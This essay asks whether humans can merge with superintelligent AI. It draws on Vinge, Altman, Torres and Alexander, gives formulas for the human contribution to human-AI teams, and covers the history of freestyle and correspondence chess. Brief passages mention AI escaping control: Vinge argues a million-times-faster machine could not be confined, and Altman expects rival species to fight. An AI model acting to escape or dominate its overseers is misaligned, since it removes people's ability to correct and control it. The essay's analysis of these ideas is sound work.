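# Can humans merge with superintelligent AI?

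## What merging would mean, and why people disagree about it

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed way for humans to keep a place in a world where machines out-think them. Two well-known supporters are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Supporters describe forms of merging that range from working closely with a program every day, to putting electrodes in the brain, to turning the brain into a machine. Critics doubt that a person would add anything to such a machine, and some doubt that the person would still exist after merging.

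A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. A chess program that can beat every living person is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. The singularity is a period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to foresee or follow.

### From Vinge to Altman

The modern use of the word "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He credited John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity" in human history, and I. J. Good, who had proposed a mechanism in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine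 that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be, and wrote that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

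Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. A computer could become superhumanly intelligent by itself. A large network could "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the person would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists could improve the brain directly. People are part of the result in every case except the first. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans.

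He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer, and that decision software let users guide it as well as consult it. He also looked at direct links to the brain. He estimated that a link carrying 100 bits a second would already help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million, though only through a web of very precisely placed electrodes. He thought it would be much harder to add a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones, because the hardware might have to be there while the embryo's brain was still forming.

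Vinge's doubts about amplification make it harder to cite him in support of merging. He had hoped to find that amplification was the safer option, but admitted that he had not. He warned that amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite". He also argued that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human one.

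In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had begun some years earlier, because phones already directed what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He wrote that no single person understood the algorithms any longer, and that they changed their users, who then improved them.

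Altman wrote that the rest could take many forms. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or they could all become "really close friends with a chatbot". Either way, he considered a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict without one. He argued that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He preferred a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Whether two such species would have to fight is a separate question from what merging means.

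His evidence that the merge is under way fits poorly with his hopes for it, because phones that "control us" and feeds that he found addictive are cases of machines steering people. If that is the early stage of the best case, it has begun badly for the people involved.

Altman returned to the theme in 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly" and that he expected some people to choose to "plug in" once fast brain links existed. He has been inconsistent about when the singularity arrives. In July 2026 he said the world was now in it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. In December he put the world "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The word has no agreed threshold, so both remarks are hard to check. Kurzweil has been more definite.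 According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, his 2005 book forecast that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

### What counts as a merge

Émile Torres, a critic of the whole programme, objects to counting a relationship with a chatbot as a merge. In *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a 2026 Truthdig article, Torres points out that some people already have intimate relationships with AI systems, and that we don't have to regard them as having merged with anything. Torres thinks Altman means something far more radical, and quotes a 2016 *New Yorker* interview in which Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres applies the same suspicion to a milder statement Altman made that May, that OpenAI wants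 to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

Torres is right that friendship is not merging. To be useful, the word "merge" should mean joining a person and an AI in order to make them one agent. Close friends still want different things and decide separately, and a person doesn't become one agent with their phone either. If scrolling through a feed counted as merging, billions of people would have merged already, and it is hard to see how that would help any of them with a superintelligence.

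Torres's account of what Altman does mean is weaker. Torres argues that a superintelligence cannot become biological, so "one team" must mean that humans become digital. But the 2017 essay gives electrodes as a way to merge, and a person with electrodes in the brain is still biological. The interview shows that Altman likes the idea of uploading, but not that he means uploading every time he says "merge".

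That leaves several different things that people call merging. The mildest is a human-AI team, in which a person and an AI produce one result together, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a chess move. Chess players call such a team a "centaur", and some writers on AI call it a "cyborg". The partners share only the result. Each keeps a separate memory, and the person can easily end the arrangement.

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. It changes how a person and an AI communicate, but it may not change either of them. Someone who uses an implant to ask a chatbot questions is using it like a faster keyboard, and the two may still be a team rather than a merged being.

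In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap parts of a brain for artificial ones a little at a time, perhaps until none of the original tissue remained. By then there would be no separate human partner. Uploading, which means running a person's mind as software, would end similarly but without the slow surgery.

Much of the disagreement about merging comes from applying evidence about one kind of merging to another. The record of human-computer chess teams is good evidence about a person working with a program on a screen, but weaker evidence about a brain that is half silicon. Likewise, an artificial brain might keep pace with a superintelligence, but that wouldn't mean a person who only subscribes to an AI service could.

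### Three objections

The blogger Scott Alexander briefly made the case against merging in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (January 2024), a reply to technologists who say they would not mind if AI replaced humanity. He listed what would have to go well for such a future to be acceptable, including whether humans and AIs would merge. He answered "not by default", and felt more confident about this than about any other item on the list.

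He began by pointing out that in thousands of years people have not merged with tools such as swords, guns, cars or laptops. This is at least partly because it would be a terrible idea, not just because we lack the technique. A surgeon could implant a gun in someone's arm today.

Alexander distinguishes a brain-computer interface from a merge. With an interface, a person could think "add 7 + 5" and a calculator in their head would return the sum, which is not much better than having the calculator in their hand. A real merge with an AI would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it is unclear in what sense the brain still belongs to the person.

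His last objection is that the combination would soon be worse than the AI by itself. In chess, he writes, grandmasters working with programs could beat programs alone for about ten years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but after that the human added nothing. Other fields might have a similar window of about ten years, but he expects it to have closed by the time anyone can build a true merge. A few eccentric rich people might merge anyway, and would end up slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

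These objections are independent, so someone could dismiss the point about tools entirely and still find the chess precedent decisive. The point about tools concerns what people would want, the one about rewiring concerns who would be left afterwards, and the one about chess concerns whether the human half would be any use.

### Measuring what the human adds

The chess objection is a claim about a quantity, which can be written down:

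C = V(human + AI) − V(AI alone)

C is the human contribution. V is the value of a result on the task's own scale, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the points won in a match. "Human + AI" is the team, and "AI alone" is the same AI doing the same task with the same time and computing power. If C is above zero, the person improves the result. If C is zero, the person makes no difference, and if C is below zero, the person makes the result worse.

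Without the condition about time and computing power, a player with a large computer could beat a program on a small one and get credit for the difference in hardware. In the comments on *Cyborg periods*, a post from the ACS research group, one commenter guessed that extra hardware could now replace whatever the human adds to a chess team.

In a May 2026 experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception, among other things. The model alone got 68.9% right. A combined system, which could use the people's answer when the model's confidence was low, got 69.3%. Subtracting the model's score from the combined system's score gives a C of +0.4 percentage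 points.

The gain was small because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the system could not identify which questions to hand to people. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect sorting could have added almost nine points. This shows that a person can know something useful and still add almost nothing to the result. The participants were not experts and GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model, so the figure may not apply to other people and models.

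C can probably fall below zero too, though this is less obvious because the human can always do whatever the AI recommends. The discussion of *Cyborg periods* contains a good argument that it can. Suppose the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases. Listening to the human then does harm unless somebody can reliably pick out the remaining 0.1%.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this on a formal footing, though they start from the opposite end and ask what an AI adds to a person. Let H be what the person knows and A what the AI reports. Let v be the most that a perfect decision-maker could cut the expected error with a given piece of information. Then the AI's added value is v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H). Swapping the roles gives the most that the person could add to the AI:

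v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A)

This number is never negative, because a perfect decision-maker ignores useless information. Real people are not perfect, and the same paper subtracts a penalty for the way they misuse what they have. One common mistake is to double-count. A doctor and an AI read the same test result, they agree, and the doctor takes the agreement for two independent opinions. The contribution that an experimenter would actually measure is therefore

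C = v(H|A) − penalty

and it drops below zero as soon as the penalty exceeds the value of what the person knew.

In that expression, what a person adds depends on whether they have information that the AI lacks, not on intelligence as such. Amin and colleagues give an invented example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either one means the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient, and they rely on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. The doctor adds a great deal here even though the AI is equally skilled, but would add almost nothing if both had looked only at the same X-ray.

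This offers some support for merging, since a superintelligence might still lack facts that only people can observe. But in the same model, if the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually beats the team, even where the two share little information. *Cyborg periods* describes three periods a field may go through: a human period, a cyborg period in which teams beat both people and AIs, and an AI period in which the human contribution is "negligible to negative". The post adds that some fields might never reach the AI period.

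### Four questions for any merge

A large C would not be enough to make merging a way through the singularity, and a C of zero would not quite rule it out. Any proposed merge has to answer four questions:

1. What does the human add?
2. Who is in control?
3. Does the person survive?
4. Could the merge come in time?

A person can have control over a decision without contributing to it, and vice versa. A manager who approves every decision of a better-informed deputy is formally in charge but adds nothing to the quality of the decisions. One test of whether a human contributes is the override, where the human rejects the AI's recommendation and does something else. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two likeliest answers to questions on which it was unsure, the people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting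 correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant, so it is doubtful that people got better at overriding it.

Speed makes control even harder. Vinge argued that people could not keep a machine locked up if it thought a million times faster than they did. A person who partnered with such a machine would face the same gap, and the machine could do more than eleven days' worth of human thinking in each second the person hesitated.

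A merge could succeed as engineering and still end the life of the person who signed up for it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents two views on whether that person would survive. Kurzweil holds that humans naturally expand how they think, and that putting language and purpose into a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Vinge raised a similar difficulty in 1993, when he wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly enlarged mind could have for the one it grew from. Torres extends the concern to the species. On this view, if everyone became digital to avoid extinction, that change would itself make humanity extinct.

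Timing is the hardest problem for supporters. A merge helps people through the singularity only if it is ready before superintelligent AI has decided the outcome without them, and Alexander's point about the closing window is that it won't be. Altman's latest remarks suggest that he feels this time pressure too. Sanders reports him saying in December 2026 that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict what happens. He did not think this had to be "a forever limit", because he expects people to get smarter. Under that plan, whether people catch up depends on how long governments can maintain the limit and how quickly anyone learns to improve human brains.

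## Chess teams: how people helped engines, and when they stopped

Garry Kasparov was at the top of world chess while engines, the programs that play chess, overtook people. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1996 he narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue, but he lost the 1997 rematch after IBM doubled the machine's processing power. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that matches between people and computers were interesting for only about ten years, because the computers were too weak before 1994 and too strong after 2004.

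He responded to the defeat by pairing human players with engines, in a format he named Advanced Chess. Computers tend to be good where people are weak, and vice versa, so he thought a grandmaster with an engine might play the best chess anyone had seen. The human and the AI were only loosely integrated, since the player read a screen, thought, and made the move.

### From León to New Hampshire

Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in the first Advanced Chess match, a six-game contest in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each man had about an hour for all his moves and a PC running an engine of his choice. They could look up openings in a database of several million games. Kasparov found the match exciting but disturbing. The engines caught tactical blunders, which freed both players to think about plans. But the players had little time to consult them, and Kasparov thought the games were far from perfect.

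A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers on both sides they drew 3–3. Kasparov's explanation was that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, and it means an engine helps the weaker calculator more. But we can't tell from the match what the human adds to the engine, because neither man played against an engine on its own.

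A better test came in 2005, when the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter, with any mix of people and computers. Each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, and first prize was $10,000. Several groups of grandmasters entered, each using more than one computer. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, also took part, but by Kasparov's account it was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

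Grandmasters led three of the last four entries. The fourth called itself ZackS, and nobody knew who was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best human on record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), so both men were ordinary club players. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a second very strong player helping him. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly been advising them, which he denied.

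Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" could beat a strong computer, and even a strong human whose process was worse. People have quoted this conclusion ever since, but the final is weak evidence for it. The winners won one game and drew three, and their opponent was another team rather than an engine playing alone. The better evidence that teams beat engines is that all the engines playing alone had been eliminated before the final.

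### What the human did

An engine chooses a move by searching. It tries each move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. In 2005 this left people several useful things to do, and Cramton and Stephen described how they did them in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005).

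They ran their engines on three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. When the engines disagreed, the two men had some basis for choosing between them, because they had studied how each one judged particular kinds of position. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the best-known champions of human-computer teams, later wrote on his blog that the human mostly picked the program for a given position and did not add chess judgement to it (*“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Marginal Revolution, 2024).

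They also directed the engines' search. They would pick a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, and Stephen would explore some lines while Cramton explored others. Then they compared the best continuations across engines. An engine working alone would have spent time on moves that a person could rule out. Cowen gave this as a main reason for the teams' advantage, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* (2013).

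The third job was to judge positions beyond the depth of the search. If an engine looks twelve moves ahead and a disaster comes on the thirteenth, it gives the position a good score. It may even choose pointless moves that delay the disaster until it is out of range. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and Cramton and Stephen considered seeing past it one of their main strengths. At move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because they had worked out Dobrov's only sensible plan and wanted to make it awkward for him. They won, though the engines' move might have won too.

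The last job was preparing openings, and it may have mattered most. Stephen had already played hundreds of games with the opening they used in that game, testing ideas against engines. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game played a few months earlier and contradicted the opening books, which rated the position as fine for Black. When they played it, they had more time on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov was already having to think.

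### How engines took the jobs over

Choosing between engines was much less useful while one engine was clearly ahead. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the director of that year's biggest freestyle tournament, explains that the engine Rybka dominated from 2007 to 2010. Comparing engines became more useful again once there were several good ones. In 2014, players used Stockfish for deep calculation, Houdini for balanced judgement and Komodo for endgames.

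Software has since also taken over the job that Cramton and Stephen did with Shredder and Fritz. In the work that prompted Cowen's 2024 post, researchers combined up to ten decision-making systems, beginning with AlphaZero, the chess program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. When one system got stuck, the combined program turned to another. It beat AlphaZero alone and was better at puzzles designed to defeat engines.

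Directing an engine's search became less valuable as engines got faster, because it takes a person time. Nickel points out that an engine playing alone uses all of its opponent's thinking time to prepare its reply, so it can often answer at once. It also plays its prepared opening moves instantly and gains the extra seconds added to its clock for each one. A person has to read the screen, decide what to examine next and enter the move.

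A game from the 2014 tournament shows how much deeper engines could search by then. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, exchanged queens and drew. He could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice, but the benefit of the sacrifice appears only about ten moves later. Several engines had rated the check as no better than a draw, and Nickel says that Günes trusted them too much. When somebody tested the position afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check as the best move, while Stockfish took three. A person could still have improved on some engines' choices in that position, but a player who let Stockfish run for a few minutes would have found the check too.

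Human help with opening preparation lasted longest. In the first 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, teams won 24 games against engines playing alone, 20 of them with White, which moves first and has more say over the opening. With Black, the teams scored less than half the points. Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing from it. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) reports that the winning entry, Intagrand, was a team of four that included a specialist in opening books and databases.

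But preparation is a doubtful human contribution. Players prepare with engines, often for weeks, to produce a file of moves. An engine playing alone can use the same file, and the engine entries in 2014 did have prepared opening books. So some of what the teams gained in the opening came from computing done in advance and shouldn't count as a human contribution.

### When the contribution reached zero

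The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote about the end of Advanced Chess. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes his four levels of machine skill. A "subhuman" machine is worse than people at a task, and a "human" one is about as good as they are. A "superhuman" machine beats the best person, but the best person using the best tools can still beat it. At the "ultrahuman" level, no person can improve the machine's results, and anyone who tries only gets in the way. Most talk of AI overtaking people is about the third level, but the fourth matters more for merging because people at that point contribute nothing or make the results worse.

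Teams were probably still ahead between 2005 and 2008, when the sponsors of the first freestyle tournament held seven more. Nickel says the results favoured teams on the whole, despite some spectacular successes for machines. One came in 2006, when an entry running Hydra won the second event. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a 2013 version of Stockfish to evaluate the moves themselves. He ranked about 850 freestyle performances together with about the same number by engines alone. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice. Their average error was slightly larger than the engines', but many of the engine games had slower time limits, which makes that comparison a little unfair to the teams.

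By November 2013 Cowen thought the turning point might be close, as he wrote in a post quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013). He said the best human-engine teams had been better than engines alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but that this might no longer be true in 2013 or 2014. People had added nothing for some time in games lasting a minute or less, though some commentators thought they still helped when players had a day for each move.

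The 2014 tournament is the best direct comparison of teams and engines, since both were among its 30 entrants and played 90-minute games. After 18 rounds, the teams led the engines 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The teams scored about 0.06 points a game more than the half point expected between equal sides, or about 0.04 more after correcting for their having White more often. If the two sides had been equally strong, the teams would have won at least 24 of the 37 decisive games by chance about one time in twenty.

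The result also depended on hardware. Thirty of the 96 games were against Cryptic, a private engine running on some of the most powerful machines in the tournament. The teams finished even against it, with four wins and four losses, so their whole lead came from the other 66 games. Most entrants had two PCs for analysis, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from the people and how much from the second computer.

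Three years later an engine won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team came third. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest machines. He had no such hopes for people playing alone. Collins quotes him describing the contest between people and machines as a few years of struggle, "Then, game over," in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*.

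Gwern put the end of the team period between 2011 and 2020, and thought the best teams were mostly drawing with the best engines by late 2015. In 2018 he described the period as "barely a decade". The Algorithmic Bridge puts the end in 2020. By contrast, a contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* believes AlphaZero would have struggled to win a single game against a good correspondence team. He was recommending a database of correspondence games that ChessBase sells, but he might be right, because correspondence players have days for each move.

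Much of this disagreement is about time limits. People stopped helping in one-minute games years before they stopped in 90-minute games, so there is no single end date. Some is about what counts as the end. A team that draws every game against an engine adds nothing to the score, but its members can still believe, as many do, that they sometimes found a better move. Organizers also ran few freestyle tournaments after 2008, which leaves long gaps in the record.

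The evidence best supports the mid-2010s as the time when people stopped helping engines in games of an hour or two. That is later than Scott Alexander's chess objection implies, since his ten years would have run out in 2007, when teams of people and engines were still winning. People remained useful for several years longer than his objection implies, but they did eventually stop helping.

### The arithmetic of overriding

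A player can only improve on an engine by overriding it, so the human contribution depends on how often the overrides are right. Suppose a player overrides the engine five times a game. A right override gains 0.04 points on average and a wrong one costs 0.06. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to make the wrong ones more expensive, because a strong opponent punishes a bad move more reliably than it rewards a slightly better one. If p is the share of overrides that are right, the player's contribution per game is

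C = 5 × [0.04p − 0.06(1 − p)]

This is zero when p is 60%. A player who is right 70% of the time adds 0.05 points a game, close to what the teams managed in 2014. A player who is right 40% of the time loses 0.10. A player who is right 55% of the time still lowers the team's score, despite being right more often than wrong.

A player can help a weaker engine and harm a stronger one, even if her own skill stays the same. Suppose she notices 90% of the engine's mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of its good moves. If the engine makes 10 mistakes in every 100 moves, she overrides it about 11 times and is right 83% of the time. If it makes only 1 mistake in 100 moves, she overrides it about 3 times and is right only 31% of the time, because she has far fewer mistakes to catch but still rejects about 2 good moves. Using the same values as before for right and wrong overrides, she gains about a quarter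 of a point per 100 moves with the weaker engine and loses about 0.08 with the stronger one.

She would need to notice that this had happened and trust herself less, which is hard in the middle of a game. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) is a candid account of trying. Daniel Naroditsky, a grandmaster, partnered with a 2008 version of Rybka against Stockfish 5. Stockfish was rated about 240 points higher than Rybka, a gap at which the weaker side should score about one point in five games. Naroditsky expected the pair to at least be hard to beat, but they lost the first two games.

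His notes record mistakes both in following Rybka and in overriding it. In the first game he "blindly followed" its top suggestion on move 15 and lost a pawn for nothing. By move 28 he had lost faith in Rybka and overrode it, but this time it was right. In the second game he overrode it correctly on move 16 and reached a position he thought was a certain draw. Stockfish shuffled its pieces for another 40 moves while he got tired. Then he almost instantly played a move that Rybka had briefly ranked first. He called it "an inexplicable howler" and wrote that he would never have played it if he had thought for himself.

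Two games are too few to show whether Naroditsky made Rybka stronger or weaker, and nobody ran Rybka alone for comparison. They do suggest that chess skill is different from knowing when to trust an engine. Cramton and Stephen seem to have been better than many grandmasters at knowing when to trust one, and Kasparov's "better process" may be little more than this skill.

### Copying the engine

In principle, a team can't be worse than its engine, because the human can always play whatever the engine recommends, as people who defend teams often point out. But a player who copies every move contributes nothing, so this shows only that a person need do no harm and gives no reason to include one. The player would still have the final say over every move, but would keep the engine's full strength only by never overruling the engine.

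In practice, people also make mistakes when copying an engine's moves. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed the games spoiled by accidents in a tournament where he had just finished sixth. Teams had to enter their moves by hand, and in three games a player turned a likely draw into a loss by clicking on the wrong square or otherwise entering the wrong move. Molina found four more input errors in games where one side already stood better. Ang joked at the time about people with computers playing on for a hundred moves "hoping for a mouseslip". Another player resigned under time pressure because he wrongly thought he had blundered.

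The full tournament had 435 games, so the three half-points lost to these accidents average well under a hundredth of a point per game. Bad overrides are a much bigger danger. But when the possible gain is close to zero, even a small loss can make the net effect negative.

Naroditsky's blunder points to another difficulty. An engine's recommendation changes as it searches, so a player who copies it has to decide when to stop the search and move. Stopping too early weakens the engine's play, and waiting too long leaves too little time for later moves. An engine playing alone has to make the same decision, but it doesn't get tired or bored after 50 moves of defence.

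### Whether chess is a guide to other work

Cowen built a general forecast on freestyle chess. His 2013 book *Average Is Over* has a chapter called "The Freestyle Future", and an interviewer quoted by Farnam Street introduced the chess team as a "potential template for future human interaction". Kirkus Reviews described him as extrapolating to all work from chess, where even a barely competent player with a computer could reliably beat a grandmaster. But by 2013 an engine could beat a grandmaster on its own, so such a win was no evidence that the barely competent player contributed anything. In November of that year, Cowen wrote that the teams' advantage might be ending.

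Gwern thought this kind of forecast was irresponsible. In comments reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he argued that engines were obviously going to keep improving and that teams were never going to be a stable arrangement. He also cited Go, a board game that computers took much longer to master than chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost one game to him after badly misjudging a position. A top player might have caught mistakes like that. Gwern thought that by the time a stronger version called Master faced the champion Ke Jie, people were far behind and would only have been a liability. He estimated that the period when people could help engines at Go lasted "a year at best".

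That figure is a guess based on the gap in strength. Gwern cites no games between a team and the program alone, so the evidence for Go is weaker than the 2014 chess results. But the direction is probably right. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best humans. The faster a program improves, the less time it spends in the range where a person can still help it, and a fast one may pass through that range before anyone has learned to work with it.

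A commenter called norswap objected that in chess and Go the options are limited and nothing is hidden from the players, and that most human work isn't like that. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalized from chess to everything else "back when the generalization was one they liked". That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer norswap. If such games are a poor guide to other work, neither supporters nor critics of merging can rely on the chess precedent.

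Case argues more generally, in *How To Become A Centaur*, that we can expect teams to last because people and AIs have different strengths. Case cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But almost all possible problems have no pattern for any method to exploit. On a particular problem one method can be far better than another, as Stockfish is at chess, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will be better than AIs at any useful task.

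Norswap's strongest point is about information. Both members of a chess team see the whole board, so the human never knows a fact that the engine lacks, but a doctor who has examined a patient may well know something that isn't in the computer's records. Chess also has a goal fixed in advance, unlike most work. These are good reasons to expect people to remain useful longer in some fields than they did in chess.

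They don't apply equally to everything the human did in a chess team, though. Deciding which of two advisers to believe, or how long to think about a problem, is part of almost any skilled job, and people lost those tasks in chess because software got better and faster at them. Jon Edwards, a correspondence player, goes further in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, where he calls his own game the canary in the coal mine and expects other disciplines to follow soon.

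## Correspondence chess: what a contest between assisted players measures

If people can still improve on a chess engine's play, they are most likely to do so in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about a move. Players used to mail their moves to each other, and most now enter them on a web server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) organizes the world championship, in which finalists play all their opponents at the same time. In the final that began in 2015, they had 50 days for every ten moves, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

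ICCF lets players use engines, and its current rules add an explicit requirement that every rated event allow computers (ICCF, 2026). Every serious game is therefore a contest between two human-AI teams. Unlike the freestyle tournaments, correspondence chess has no engines playing alone to compare the teams with.

Let A be the strength of one side's engine and computer with nobody helping, and let C be the human contribution, as before. The first side's advantage over the second is then

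(A₁ − A₂) + (C₁ − C₂)

With equal equipment, the result depends only on the difference between the two people. Two players will score equally whether both add a great deal to their engines' play or both add nothing.

### A world title won with two wins

Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship (2020–2022) with two wins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he admits to "considerable fortune" and says one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

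Most players in Edwards's final beat the player who came last, who lost 13 of his 16 games according to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. One win therefore did little to set a player apart, but two were enough for the title. Without the clerical error, Edwards would probably have been one of a large group with one win each.

Edwards had once been able to win by doing more research than his opponents, as in a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. At move 21, engines of the time favoured castling, a routine move that shelters the king, because it left Edwards a pawn ahead. A specialist book gave the same move. But the extra pawn was worthless, because castling led to an ending in which each side had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours. A bishop can never leave its colour, so Edwards's bishop could not attack anything on the dark squares, and his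 opponent could block the pawns there for good.

Edwards moved a rook instead. This led to a similar ending with rooks in place of the queens. He had worked out that he could win it, and he did, 56 moves later. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endings apart, but a patient person could reason about what each would look like.

In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a move that seemed at first to lose a piece but worked because of a bishop sacrifice four moves later. He describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed".

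Edwards thinks neural-network engines have closed this route. Older engines scored positions largely by rules programmers had written, such as counting pieces, and relied on search to correct the score. A neural network learns from a very large number of positions which features tend to lead to a win, so it can often judge an ending without calculating it to the end. Edwards found serious errors in almost all his old games when he analysed them with the new engines, but he doesn't report how the engines rated the rook move.

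Edwards thinks people's main hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the championship final, planning to make Osipov push one pawn step by step down the board. Getting the pawn to its second step took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He changed plans and the game was drawn at move 119, so even if he had seen further than the engines, he couldn't turn it into a win.

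### Finals made of draws

The championship tables support Edwards's claim about how rare wins have become, but they don't fully support his explanation. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, and the rest come from ICCF's reports.

| Final | Years | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
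| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 80 | 59% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% |

The share of draws rose fastest between the finals that began in 2007 and 2011. Conventional engines on faster computers had already removed most of the wins before Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, so neural networks can explain only the last part of the change. The timing also fits the freestyle record, in which human help stopped improving engines' results in the mid-2010s.

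The recent percentages make the finals look more decisive than they were. In Edwards's final, at least 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve the last-placed player were draws. The 33rd final had ten wins, all resulting from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, as Tani (2025) explained to ICCF's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The other sixteen finalists drew all 120 games among themselves. The ten players credited with wins over Dronov share the title, and the six who had drawn with him missed out.

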